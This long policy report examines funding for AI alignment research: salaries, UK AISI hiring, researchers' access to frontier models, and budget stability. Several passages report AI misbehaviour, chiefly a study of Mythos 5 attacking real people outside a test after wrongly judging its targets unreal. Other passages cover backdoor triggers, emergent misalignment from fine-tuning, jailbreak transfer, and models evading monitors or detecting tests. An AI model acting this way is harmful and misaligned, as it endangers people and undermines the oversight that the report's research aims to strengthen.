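Alignment researchers are hard to count because their job titles often don't identify them and the labs' staffing figures are internal. Academics write most of the published research on AI safety, so the labs don't employ everyone who can do it. The worst shortage is of senior researchers. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that UK AISI finds it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior ones. Resolution's founders called the lack of experienced researchers a bottleneck for anyone trying to spend money on alignment.

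### What employers pay

UK AISI pays most of its researchers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to the AI Security Institute's *Control Red Team*, a job notice from September 2026. Much of this is a "technical allowance" on top of a civil service salary. At the highest grade, the salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The institute also contributes 28.97 percent of the salary, but not the allowance, to a pension. At that grade, the contribution is about £21,600, or 15 percent of total pay. Team leads earn £125,000 to £135,000, according to the institute's *Workstream Lead*.

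The government is willing to pay one scientist more than the senior officials who run its AI work. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, from June 2026, advertised the institute's top research post at £230,000 to £240,000. The director who would lead the institute alongside that person would earn at most £162,500, according to the institute's *Director AISI*. The official in charge of AI for the whole department would earn at most £174,000, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*.

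The labs pay much more. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) offered $350,000 to $500,000, and Anthropic's later *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) gave a single figure of $350,000. A listing from Effective Altruism gave a range of $250,000 to $445,000 plus equity for an alignment post at OpenAI.

Salaries at nonprofits vary widely. FAR AI's *Research Scientist*, an undated notice from a safety research nonprofit, offers $80,000 to $175,000. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* gives a scale of $236,000 to $930,000, with most strong researchers joining at $236,000 or $346,000. The table converts British salaries at an assumed rate of $1.35 to the pound.

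| Employer and post | Place | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI, research scientist | Remote | $80,000–175,000 |
| UK AISI, researcher | London | $88,000–196,000 |
| UK AISI, workstream lead | UK | $169,000–182,000 |
| UK AISI, chief research officer | London | $311,000–324,000 |
| Resolution, research scientist | Berkeley | $236,000–930,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | San Francisco | $250,000–445,000, plus equity |
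| Anthropic, alignment researcher | San Francisco | $350,000–500,000 |

Some of the pay gap exists because salaries are lower in London than in San Francisco, so the labs' London salaries would make a fairer comparison with government pay. But lab equity can be worth a great deal. For university pay, the best available guide is a remark in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that Resolution pays well above academic and nonprofit norms but won't match the labs' equity.

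A public employer therefore has to compete with philanthropists as well as labs. Resolution's lowest salary is higher than any on UK AISI's ordinary pay scale. A team lead at the institute could more than double their pay by taking a comparable job at Resolution, where someone who can run a large area of research would typically start at $451,000.

### What extra money buys when researchers are scarce

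A funder could respond by paying more, but some of the money would go to raises rather than research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data to show that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' pay. The effect was strongest in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary on the study, reports that mining and civil engineers, who did little defense work, got no such raise. This makes it more likely that the spending caused the raises. Goolsbee argues that the supply of scientists hardly responds to pay, so funders mostly bid against other employers for the same people. Estimates that don't account for the higher pay may overstate the effects of research policy by 30 to 50 percent.

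Suppose a 1 percent rise in pay draws 0.5 percent more researchers into a field, and total spending on their salaries rises by 10 percent. Spending is pay times the number of researchers, so for small changes the percentage increases in the two roughly add up to the increase in spending. If pay rises by x percent, then

x + 0.5x = 10

and x is about 6.7. Pay rises by 6.7 percent and the amount of research by only 3.3 percent. Two thirds of the new money has gone on higher pay. If the same 1 percent raise drew 2 percent more researchers, the proportions would be reversed, with 6.7 percent more research and 3.3 percent higher pay.

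The funder may not notice the problem, because its own program will look successful. If 1,000 researchers earn £100,000 each and a new public program has £10 million for salaries, then under the first set of assumptions pay settles at about £106,600 and the program hires 94 people. But the other employers' £100 million then pays for 62 fewer researchers, so the field gains only 32. Labs can also afford to match the program's offers, which would raise pay further and leave the program with fewer people.

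Goolsbee counts the loss of researchers to other employers as a cost, because public money crowds out private invention. For neglected research, drawing them away can be the purpose of the program. If the 62 researchers would otherwise have refined RLHF at a lab, the public gains by moving them to learning theory even if the field hardly grows. Irving makes a similar argument to safety researchers at the labs. He argues that so many of them already work there that one more adds less than in a government or a nonprofit, although he thinks it would probably be bad if they all left at once. But if the 62 come from small nonprofits where they were already studying learning theory, the program has paid a premium to change their employer.

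The supply of alignment researchers may also respond more strongly than the supply of physicists did, because a mathematician or economist can start working on alignment without another degree.

### Grants that bring in new people

Funders can try to increase the supply of researchers directly. Romer, in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argued that American policymakers had subsidized companies' demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them. In alignment, the obvious way to avoid that mistake is to pay for doctorates. This adds researchers instead of hiring them away from other employers, but each doctorate takes years, and a lab may then hire the graduate. Irving thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could plausibly arrive in two or three years. If he is right, a student who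 starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish too late to help prepare for it.

Grants to established researchers in other fields work faster. An economist at Yale already has a salary, so a grant can pay for a junior colleague and some time away from teaching without matching a lab's offer. UK AISI received more than 800 applications, which suggests that many people would do alignment research if somebody paid for it, though some applicants were surely in the field already.

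The grants most likely to raise pay are those that require a record in alignment, such as senior fellowships and money for new institutes led by well-known people. These grants can still be good value because newcomers need guidance, and a senior researcher who advises ten of them may well be worth a lab salary. A program that pays only for newcomers would soon run short of people to guide them.

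Job requirements also affect the supply of alignment researchers. In its job notice for the control team, UK AISI asks for evidence of skill with machine-learning experiments, but not for a degree or previous work on AI safety. Resolution's philosophy program will consider people who are new to alignment if they can explain why they want to switch. Both employers can therefore bring new people into the field, even while they compete for its most experienced researchers.

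### How UK AISI hired its staff

The British civil service normally hires through open competition, which is slow. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that top AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. In 2024 the institute asked the commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for another way to recruit them.

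The law lets the commission exempt jobs from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The commission tested "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for certain kinds of roles without open competition, provided it put candidates through several technical and behavioral interviews. The institute reported regularly on whom it hired, and the commission raised the number of exemptions as it gained confidence in the process. The commission has since offered the same arrangement to other organizations. Hiring without open competition makes favoritism easier, so the commission publishes the exemptions it approves for more senior posts.

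The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) shows that the institute hired its head of alignment this way in April 2025. It had hired a head of testing days earlier on a 24-month temporary appointment. Temporary posts bring people in quickly, but they mean some staff will soon be looking for their next job.

The approach worked well for recruitment. UK AISI has hired over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their work ranges from cyberattacks to biological weapons, and only some of them work on alignment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count this hiring among the institute's successes in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, because the institute pays less than the private sector.

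In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks in time to act. Few senior technical people worked close to policy, and he thought he could do more good at AISI than on a lab's safety team. Of the many people he consulted, all but one agreed. He also called the move a "personal relief", because safety work at a lab speeds up AI in general as well as making it safer, and a lab could not have offered him that relief by raising his salary.

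After two years, Irving still thought government had advantages that labs lacked. The institute works closely with national security officials and policymakers, and other governments listen to it. When it presented its own findings together with research from nonprofits that test AI models, foreign officials took the combined work more seriously than they would have taken the nonprofits' research alone.

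Irving found the institute less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he arrived. It became slightly more bureaucratic as it grew, but he writes in *Reflections on AISI* that the friction of working inside government has in many ways decreased, because the staff earned more freedom by producing good results. His account may be somewhat rosy, since he still advises the institute and recruits for it, and the 80,000 Hours interviewer used to work there with him. Even so, his experience suggests that a government can give researchers enough freedom to do good work, at least in a small unit with strong political support.

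### From the institute to Resolution

Irving announced in May 2026 that he was leaving for family reasons. His partner would be better off in the United States, and he could do his work only in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. A higher salary or fewer rules would probably not have kept him.

In June, Geoffrey Irving and six others launched a nonprofit called Sequent. They renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a friend had just founded a formal verification company also called Sequent (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Two of the other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute's alignment team, and more of the team followed. The remaining four came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. Resolution has a $160 million philanthropic grant and hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within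 two years of its launch. That could make it more than half the size of the institute's technical staff at the time.

The founders considered joining a lab, which would have given them access to frontier models and good security, but they feared it would gradually pull them into its own urgent work. They also thought they "might need to yell", because they may find only reasons why alignment is hard, and they expect that saying so loudly will be easier from outside.

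Resolution's founders also worry about how their hiring will affect other organizations. Resolution wants experienced researchers, whom other new organizations also need to get started. It does not plan to hire early-career researchers who need a lot of mentoring, so it could draw senior researchers away from the places that train beginners. The founders hope other organizations will create more junior posts. This is Goolsbee's problem on a small scale, except that a charity is competing for the researchers and a government institute is among those losing staff.

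In an earlier job notice, the UK AI Security Institute promised new alignment staff coaching from research directors such as Irving and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor. Its careers page now lists both as former staff. This is a considerable loss for the government, and they will be hard to replace because the institute attracts junior people easily but struggles to hire senior ones.

One could also see Resolution as a return on public money. Irving had already worked on AI for a decade before he joined the government, but he learned there how much independent researchers could do, and his team's work with Timaeus persuaded the founders to combine the two groups. DARPA's managers have often helped a field in a similar way, by connecting researchers. Resolution also plans to publish most of its research, so the government and everyone else can use it.

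The move probably helps alignment theory, since the researchers now have more money and more colleagues. But the government has lost some of its ability to judge such work and advise ministers on it, and Irving's continued role as an adviser only partly makes up for that. The move also carries a risk for the field, because the researchers may not have a public team to return to if Resolution's donor loses interest in a few years.

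The staff who followed Irving may have left for higher salaries, or simply to keep working with him on theory. UK AISI could ask people why they leave and publish the results without names. If most of them would have stayed for another £50,000 a year, keeping them would cost little compared with a £27 million grant fund.

### The institute's alignment work since then

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to replace its senior researchers. In June it advertised for a chief research officer with a strong record of original work on frontier AI. It expected the person to stay for at least a year, but did not make this a contractual duty. In October it was also inviting interest from possible research directors on its job board.

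Two of the eight openings on the board concerned alignment. One was to lead a team on the risks of AI agents. A notice for the same team from before Irving's departure, the AI Security Institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, describes its work as studying how people could lose the ability to correct or shut down AI systems, and looking for remedies beyond the usual alignment and control research. The other was on the Alignment Red Team, which looks for signs of misalignment in frontier models, according to the institute's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. In September the institute was also hiring people to attack the monitors that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs use to catch misbehaving AI agents.

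The institute also still publishes alignment research. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. They recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

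This is valuable work for a government to do, but it is experimental and focuses on current systems. None of the October openings was specifically for theory, though eight vacancies are a small sample and the remaining staff may still be doing theoretical research. If they are not, the British government now supports alignment theory mainly through grants, and the people best able to guide those grants work for a nonprofit in Berkeley.

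## Access to frontier models and computing power: what outside researchers need and get

Researchers outside the labs lack the labs' models and computing power as well as their salaries. How much this holds them back depends on what they study. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) found that different areas of safety research need very different kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) set out what each kind allows an outside auditor to do. Both papers predate today's models, so their accounts of what outsiders get are out of date, but the levels of access they describe still apply. The table lists these levels roughly from easiest to hardest for a lab to grant. The last row, the ability to run large training experiments, matters more to alignment researchers than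 to auditors.

| Access | Alignment research that needs it | Alignment research that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs (black-box access) | Testing whether a model flatters its users | Agent foundations |
| Fine-tuning | Building model organisms | Staging debates between copies of an existing model |
| Activations and gradients | Mechanistic interpretability | Attacking a monitor that reads only an agent's actions |
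| Weights | Editing a model to remove dangerous knowledge | Interpretability through a remote service |
| Training checkpoints and data | Tracing when and why a trait appeared | Searching for inputs that break a finished model |
| Large training runs | Testing a new optimizer at frontier scale | Brown and Young's maze experiments |

### What each level adds

Black-box access means using a model only by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because black-box tests show how the system behaves when people use it. But they can't rule out rare failures. Suppose a model turns malicious only when its input contains one particular sequence of three words, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000³ (125 trillion) such sequences, and a tester who tried a million a second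 would need almost four years to try them all.

Fine-tuning lets researchers see how further training on examples they choose could change a model. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes produced malicious advice, or claims that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. The team made this important discovery about how training generalizes without seeing GPT-4o's weights.

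With access to a model's internals, researchers can compute gradients, which show how the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. For an image classifier that reads 10,000 pixel values, a tester who can only query the model has to change one pixel value at a time, so estimating the gradient takes 10,001 queries. Someone with the weights can compute it exactly with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Text is harder because a word can't change slightly, but researchers can still use gradients to choose which replacements to try first. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by searching this way on open models, then trying the resulting attacks on the closed ones.

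A model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to users' politics. A black-box tester can only look for examples of pandering, but a researcher who can read activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, can train a small classifier to predict from them whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is better evidence than a set of harmless answers, although the classifier may have failed because it was too weak.

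Little of this work requires a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets researchers run any computation on a model but not copy it. They say this allows every technique for studying the model itself. The great advantage of a copy is that researchers can keep it. If a developer retires a hosted model halfway through a study, the researcher may never be able to repeat the first half.

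Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Even developers of open-weight models usually release only the final version. One exception is Pythia, a family of models that the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2023 with public training data and 154 checkpoints per model. It is useful for studying how traits develop, but its largest model has only 12 billion parameters.

### What outsiders get now

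Labs give the most access to evaluators, who check whether particular models are dangerous, but even their access has often been limited. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues reported in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often had only black-box access, limited information that they frequently couldn't verify, and days rather than weeks to finish. The evaluators UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

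Government institutes now have better access than most outside researchers. UK AISI has a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. It also worked with its American counterpart, CAISI, to test the Chinese model Kimi K3. They compared it with American closed models whose system-level safeguards were disabled, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on.

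Among nonprofits, the evaluation group METR has unusually deep access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside frontier companies, with participation from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the terms. Six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block publication and can require cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

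None of this does much to help a mathematician with a new idea about training, because evaluators get access to judge a company's models, not to develop alignment methods. The labs mainly offer other researchers credits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programs that pay for outsiders' use of their models, which makes black-box access cheaper but doesn't give researchers access to the models' internals.

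Public services give researchers deeper access, but to other models. The US National Science Foundation put $9 million into the National Deep Inference Fabric, led by David Bau of Northeastern University, which hosts large open-weight models on shared machines. A researcher can submit a short program that, for example, runs a prompt, reads the activations in one layer, sets some of them to zero and lets the model continue. The service runs the program and returns the results. This lets a small university group experiment on a model far too large for its own computers, provided the developer has released the weights.

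Public computing has grown too. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and the British government wants to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot has since 2024 offered researchers time on public machines and on capacity donated by companies. One of the public machines, Vista in Texas, has 600 GH200 chips.

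These machines are large for a university project and small for a frontier lab. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, took 30.84 million hours of work by chips of the same generation. If Isambard-AI did nothing else, repeating that one run would take about

30,840,000 / (5,448 × 24) ≈ 236 days

A project with 1 percent of Isambard-AI for a year would get about 477,000 chip-hours, a third of what Meta used for the smallest model in the same family. That is plenty for fine-tuning and interpretability but far too little to test whether an optimizer like Silverstein's works at frontier scale, so a funder who backs such an optimizer needs a lab to run that test.

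### What privileged access revealed at Anthropic

METR assessed Anthropic's models several times in 2026, with different access each time. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and the set was too easy to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects that take multiple weeks. It based this judgment partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

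In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the internal version of the report, which Anthropic had published in August with parts removed. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version convinced them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

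The reviewers changed their view because they could read a document, without running any experiments on the models. Casper and colleagues call this kind of access "outside-the-box" access, and it also covers code, training methods and internal test results. It costs a lab much less to provide than computing time, so a public funder could reasonably ask for it first. For example, a list of alignment methods that a lab had tried and abandoned might save a grant program from paying to try them again.

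The public version of the same risk report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate of just under two and calling a figure above two plausible. METR saw the private version and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, and also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

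Access of this kind can answer an evaluator's question without giving other researchers the evidence to answer it themselves. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment it could redact anything that was not already public, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows readers where the gaps are but doesn't give scientists the redacted results they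 would need to build on.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the October announcement that METR has too few staff, that it is too close socially to lab employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome conclusions is some evidence against the complaint about social ties, and METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment. The complaint about revocation is harder to answer and matters most to a public funder, because a three-year grant is a poor investment if the project depends on access that a company can end partway through.

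### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers who can't access the internals of a closed model can study an open-weight one, and how well this works depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured that lag in hacking. UK AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer attacks on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to UK AISI, outside data put the lag in more general abilities at four to eight months.

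If progress speeds up, open models can trail by fewer months and still be just as far behind in ability. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that, across all developers, models have improved about 1.4 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months represents as much progress as 5.6 to 9.8 months used to, which is almost exactly the old gap. The comparison is rough because METR measured general ability and AISI measured hacking, but it is a reason not to assume that open models are catching up.

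A finding on an older or weaker model is most likely to carry over to a newer or stronger one if it depends on something both models share. A theorem applies to both if both meet its assumptions. The attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 carried over from open models, presumably because the models had learned similar weaknesses. Betley's team found that training on insecure code had broad effects in several models, though their strength varied a good deal.

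Failures found on older models probably carry over to newer ones better than successes do. If an older model can deceive a monitor, a more capable one probably can too. If the monitor catches the older model every time, that is much weaker evidence that it will catch the newer one. Researchers can't study some traits on a weaker model at all. For example, if a model can't tell when it is being tested, they can't use it to learn how models behave when they can tell.

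Similar ability also doesn't mean similar alignment, because each company trains its models differently. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology, but refused none of the risky tasks it was given in either subject. A study of how refusals break down would get very different results from GLM-5.2 than from a model that refuses often. AISI also warns that its results can't be used to predict whether open models will match the big jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer open model, is still well behind the leading American systems.

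Researchers can learn more from older models by testing several generations. Suppose a monitor misses 2 percent of sabotage attempts by one open model, 5 percent by its successor, and 10 and 20 percent by the next two. A researcher who tested only the first model would call the monitor a success, while one who tested all four would expect it to fail badly on the next model, even without access to that model. Funders could budget for repeat experiments whenever a better open model comes out. A two-year project that starts with a model four to seven months behind the frontier and never switches will finish with one 28 to 31 months behind.

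Relying on open models also creates a political problem, because a government could end up funding research that depends on releases it would rather prevent. AISI depends on model weights for some of its own safety research, but it warns that releasing a dangerous model creates a permanent risk of misuse, since nobody can recall the copies.

### New barriers

Labs do not release some of their most capable models. Anthropic disclosed in its August report an internal system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and which the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If alignment problems appear first in models like this, outside researchers will learn about them late or from the company.

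*Model access for third-parties*, a forum essay, predicts that the gap between what lab employees and outsiders can use will widen. The concern is that outsiders will lack models to help with their research, as well as models to study. AI systems increasingly do research themselves, so a lab's safety team may have much better assistants than a university group working on the same problem. More funding can't close that gap if the better model is not for sale.

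Governments can also cut off access to models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this alongside a June executive order that seeks government access to top models up to 30 days before release, under an officially voluntary scheme. Researchers can't plan around sudden withdrawals. A 19-day gap will not ruin a research project, but a longer one in the middle of an experiment could waste months of work. Export controls also often depend on nationality, so a lasting restriction could leave some members of an international team without access. The government's early access helps outside researchers only if officials are willing to share what they learn.

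Security requirements are hardest on small organizations because many of the costs do not shrink with the number of staff. If a lab requires its partners to employ a security engineer at £150,000 a year, the cost per researcher is £1,500 at an institute with 100 researchers and £30,000 at a nonprofit with five. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defense think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not get in the way of safety-critical evaluation. Someone still has to pay for the security, which a grant limited to research staff would not cover.

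### The labs' objections

Labs have three main reasons to refuse deeper access. The first is security. Someone who can fine-tune a model and inspect its safety filters learns how to get around them, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk with temporary accounts, logs of everything a visitor does, and secure on-site rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites, is a precedent from a more dangerous field. But these measures work better for a few trained inspectors than for several hundred academics.

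The second objection is that outside access could expose trade secrets. Outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from details as small as the probabilities it assigns to words, and an evaluator who works for several labs may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Casper and colleagues reply that a lab's own employees may be a bigger risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them. That is a fair point about how well labs really keep secrets, but outside access would still add to the leaks through employees. The objection is also weaker for older models, whose design competitors may have already matched or passed.

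Giving outside researchers access also costs labs money. Engineers have to set it up and answer questions, and a slow evaluation can delay a release. A public funder could cover these costs. If a lab engineer who costs $500,000 a year can support ten outside projects, that is $50,000 per project, about 8 percent of an average Alignment Project grant. Computing would cost extra, but if money is the obstacle, it is a fairly small one. A lab that still refuses after an offer to cover its costs is probably more worried about something else, such as what the researchers might find.

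### Four remedies

Voluntary agreements are the quickest remedy and have produced most of the access that exists. They let a lab and an institute work out details that legislators could not foresee. But a lab can choose friendly partners, avoid awkward subjects and withdraw when it likes. A funder can reduce the risk of withdrawal by asking, before it commits any money, for access to a fixed version of the model for the length of the grant.

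Governments could also make research access a condition when they buy AI systems. This requires no new law, and a department that relies on a model has an interest in research on its flaws. But labs can turn down the contract if the condition is too demanding. The condition is also unlikely to cover a model like Model 2, which no customer can buy.

Legal duties can reach further. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but leaves the word vague. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels: black-box access with basic information, which might be enough for a minor update; some access to internals for a large jump in ability; and full white-box access for the most dramatic advances or when the release decision depends on the results. These levels would make the duty easier to enforce, but it would still cover only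 evaluators. The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer precedent for alignment research. It lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. A similar right of access to AI models would help academics whose questions don't concern any particular release, though companies might do the minimum and argue about each request.

The last option is a secure public facility, where researchers could run experiments on closed models without being able to copy them. Casper and colleagues describe a procedure in which researchers develop their experiment on a mock version of the model, then submit the code to run on the real one. An open-weight model could serve as the mock version, much as the open-source drone did in HACMS. A shared facility would also spread the cost of security over many small teams. Public computers like Isambard-AI already have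 the hardware for experiments that don't involve large training runs.

It would still need labs to hand over their weights, which they are more likely to do for models they no longer sell. A year-old closed model would be useful for studying how the lab trained it, not for its raw ability, which open models already match. If the lab also supplied checkpoints and some of the training data, researchers could study step by step how a commercial alignment method changed a model. They can't learn this about Claude or GPT from the open weights of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

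## Budget records: how steady public and philanthropic money has been

A secure facility for studying closed models would need money for years after it opened, and so would a group of theorists. Governments and foundations have put substantial sums into AI safety since 2023, but very little of that money is committed for that long.

### Britain's institute and its grants

The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with an initial £100 million and turned it into a permanent institute, UK AISI, that November. The government promised to hold the institute's annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. UK AISI says its budget is £66 million per financial year and mentions "long-term resourcing commitments".

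The science department is responsible for £58.5 billion of public research and development over the four years to March 2030, according to its annual report (DSIT, 2026). Four years of the institute's budget come to £264 million, less than half of 1 percent of this funding, so Britain could easily afford to double the institute's budget.

The institute has kept its funding through a change of name and the closure of its department. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, and a statement on the UK Parliament website described its focus as serious risks with security implications. Alignment fits that description only if losing control of an AI system counts as a security risk, and the institute has so far assumed that it does. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and his government disbanded the science department. Computer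 Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warning that such a change takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. The government's web page for the institute now places it in the Cabinet Office, while the institute's own site still names the science department.

ARIA has better protection because the law that created it bars ministers from dissolving it for its first ten years. Its initial five-year budget was £800 million, and the government later raised its funding to £1 billion, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*. But the law protects the agency, not its AI safety work, which ARIA can shrink or redirect at any time.

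UK AISI's grants have been less steady than its core budget. In May 2024 the government announced an £8.5 million scheme, and Computing's *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'* reported that promising proposals would grow into long-term projects. The resulting Systemic Safety Grants totalled at most £4 million. The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project followed in 2025. Each scheme had a different subject, so a team that did well in one could not count on funding from the next. Grants are probably the easiest spending for an institute to postpone, because it can skip a round without dismissing anyone.

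### The extra £120 million

In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million (about $161 million) for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money is for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not mention alignment grants or say how many years the money would cover. It would nearly double the institute's annual budget if spread over two years, or raise it by 45 percent if spread over four.

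Some of this money may well reach alignment, since the institute's own staff study it. The institute might also be able to spend part of it on outsiders, and £27 million, less than a quarter of the total, would pay for another Alignment Project of the same size. HM Treasury can earmark money for outsiders, as it did in the same package with a £25 million challenge fund for companies working on AI and cybersecurity. But it listed £415 million in all for AI security, including biosecurity and cyber defense, without setting any aside for alignment grants.

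By August the institute no longer expected a second round of the Alignment Project that year. This is a little surprising, because ministers have said they care about alignment. One told the House of Lords in June that it was "something we are supporting in particular", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Five weeks after the October announcement, the institute's directors gave the prime minister a strong argument for increasing the institute's funding. In their letter, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI could advance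 faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

The directors run a body that would benefit from a larger budget, but their point was not new. When the institute was founded, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had already said that the ability to develop powerful systems outpaced the ability to make them safe. Three years of fairly steady funding have given Britain a much better understanding of the problem, but a budget aimed at testing and standards pays for only part of the work of solving it.

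### American programs

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, worth $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provided part of the money. The program funded research on designing machine-learning systems that stay safe, including in conditions their designers did not foresee. It excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on ordinary tasks. This was a sensible way to direct more money to work that would otherwise go unfunded, because companies already pay for ordinary performance.

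The foundation awarded $10.9 million in the first year and set a second deadline for proposals in January 2024. It does not appear to have renewed the program after that. The grants run for several years, so some teams may still have money, but when it runs out they will have to compete with every other topic in the field for funding from general computer science programs. On the first test of sustained funding, the program did no better than the Alignment Project has so far, even though a large public agency and a rich foundation both backed it.

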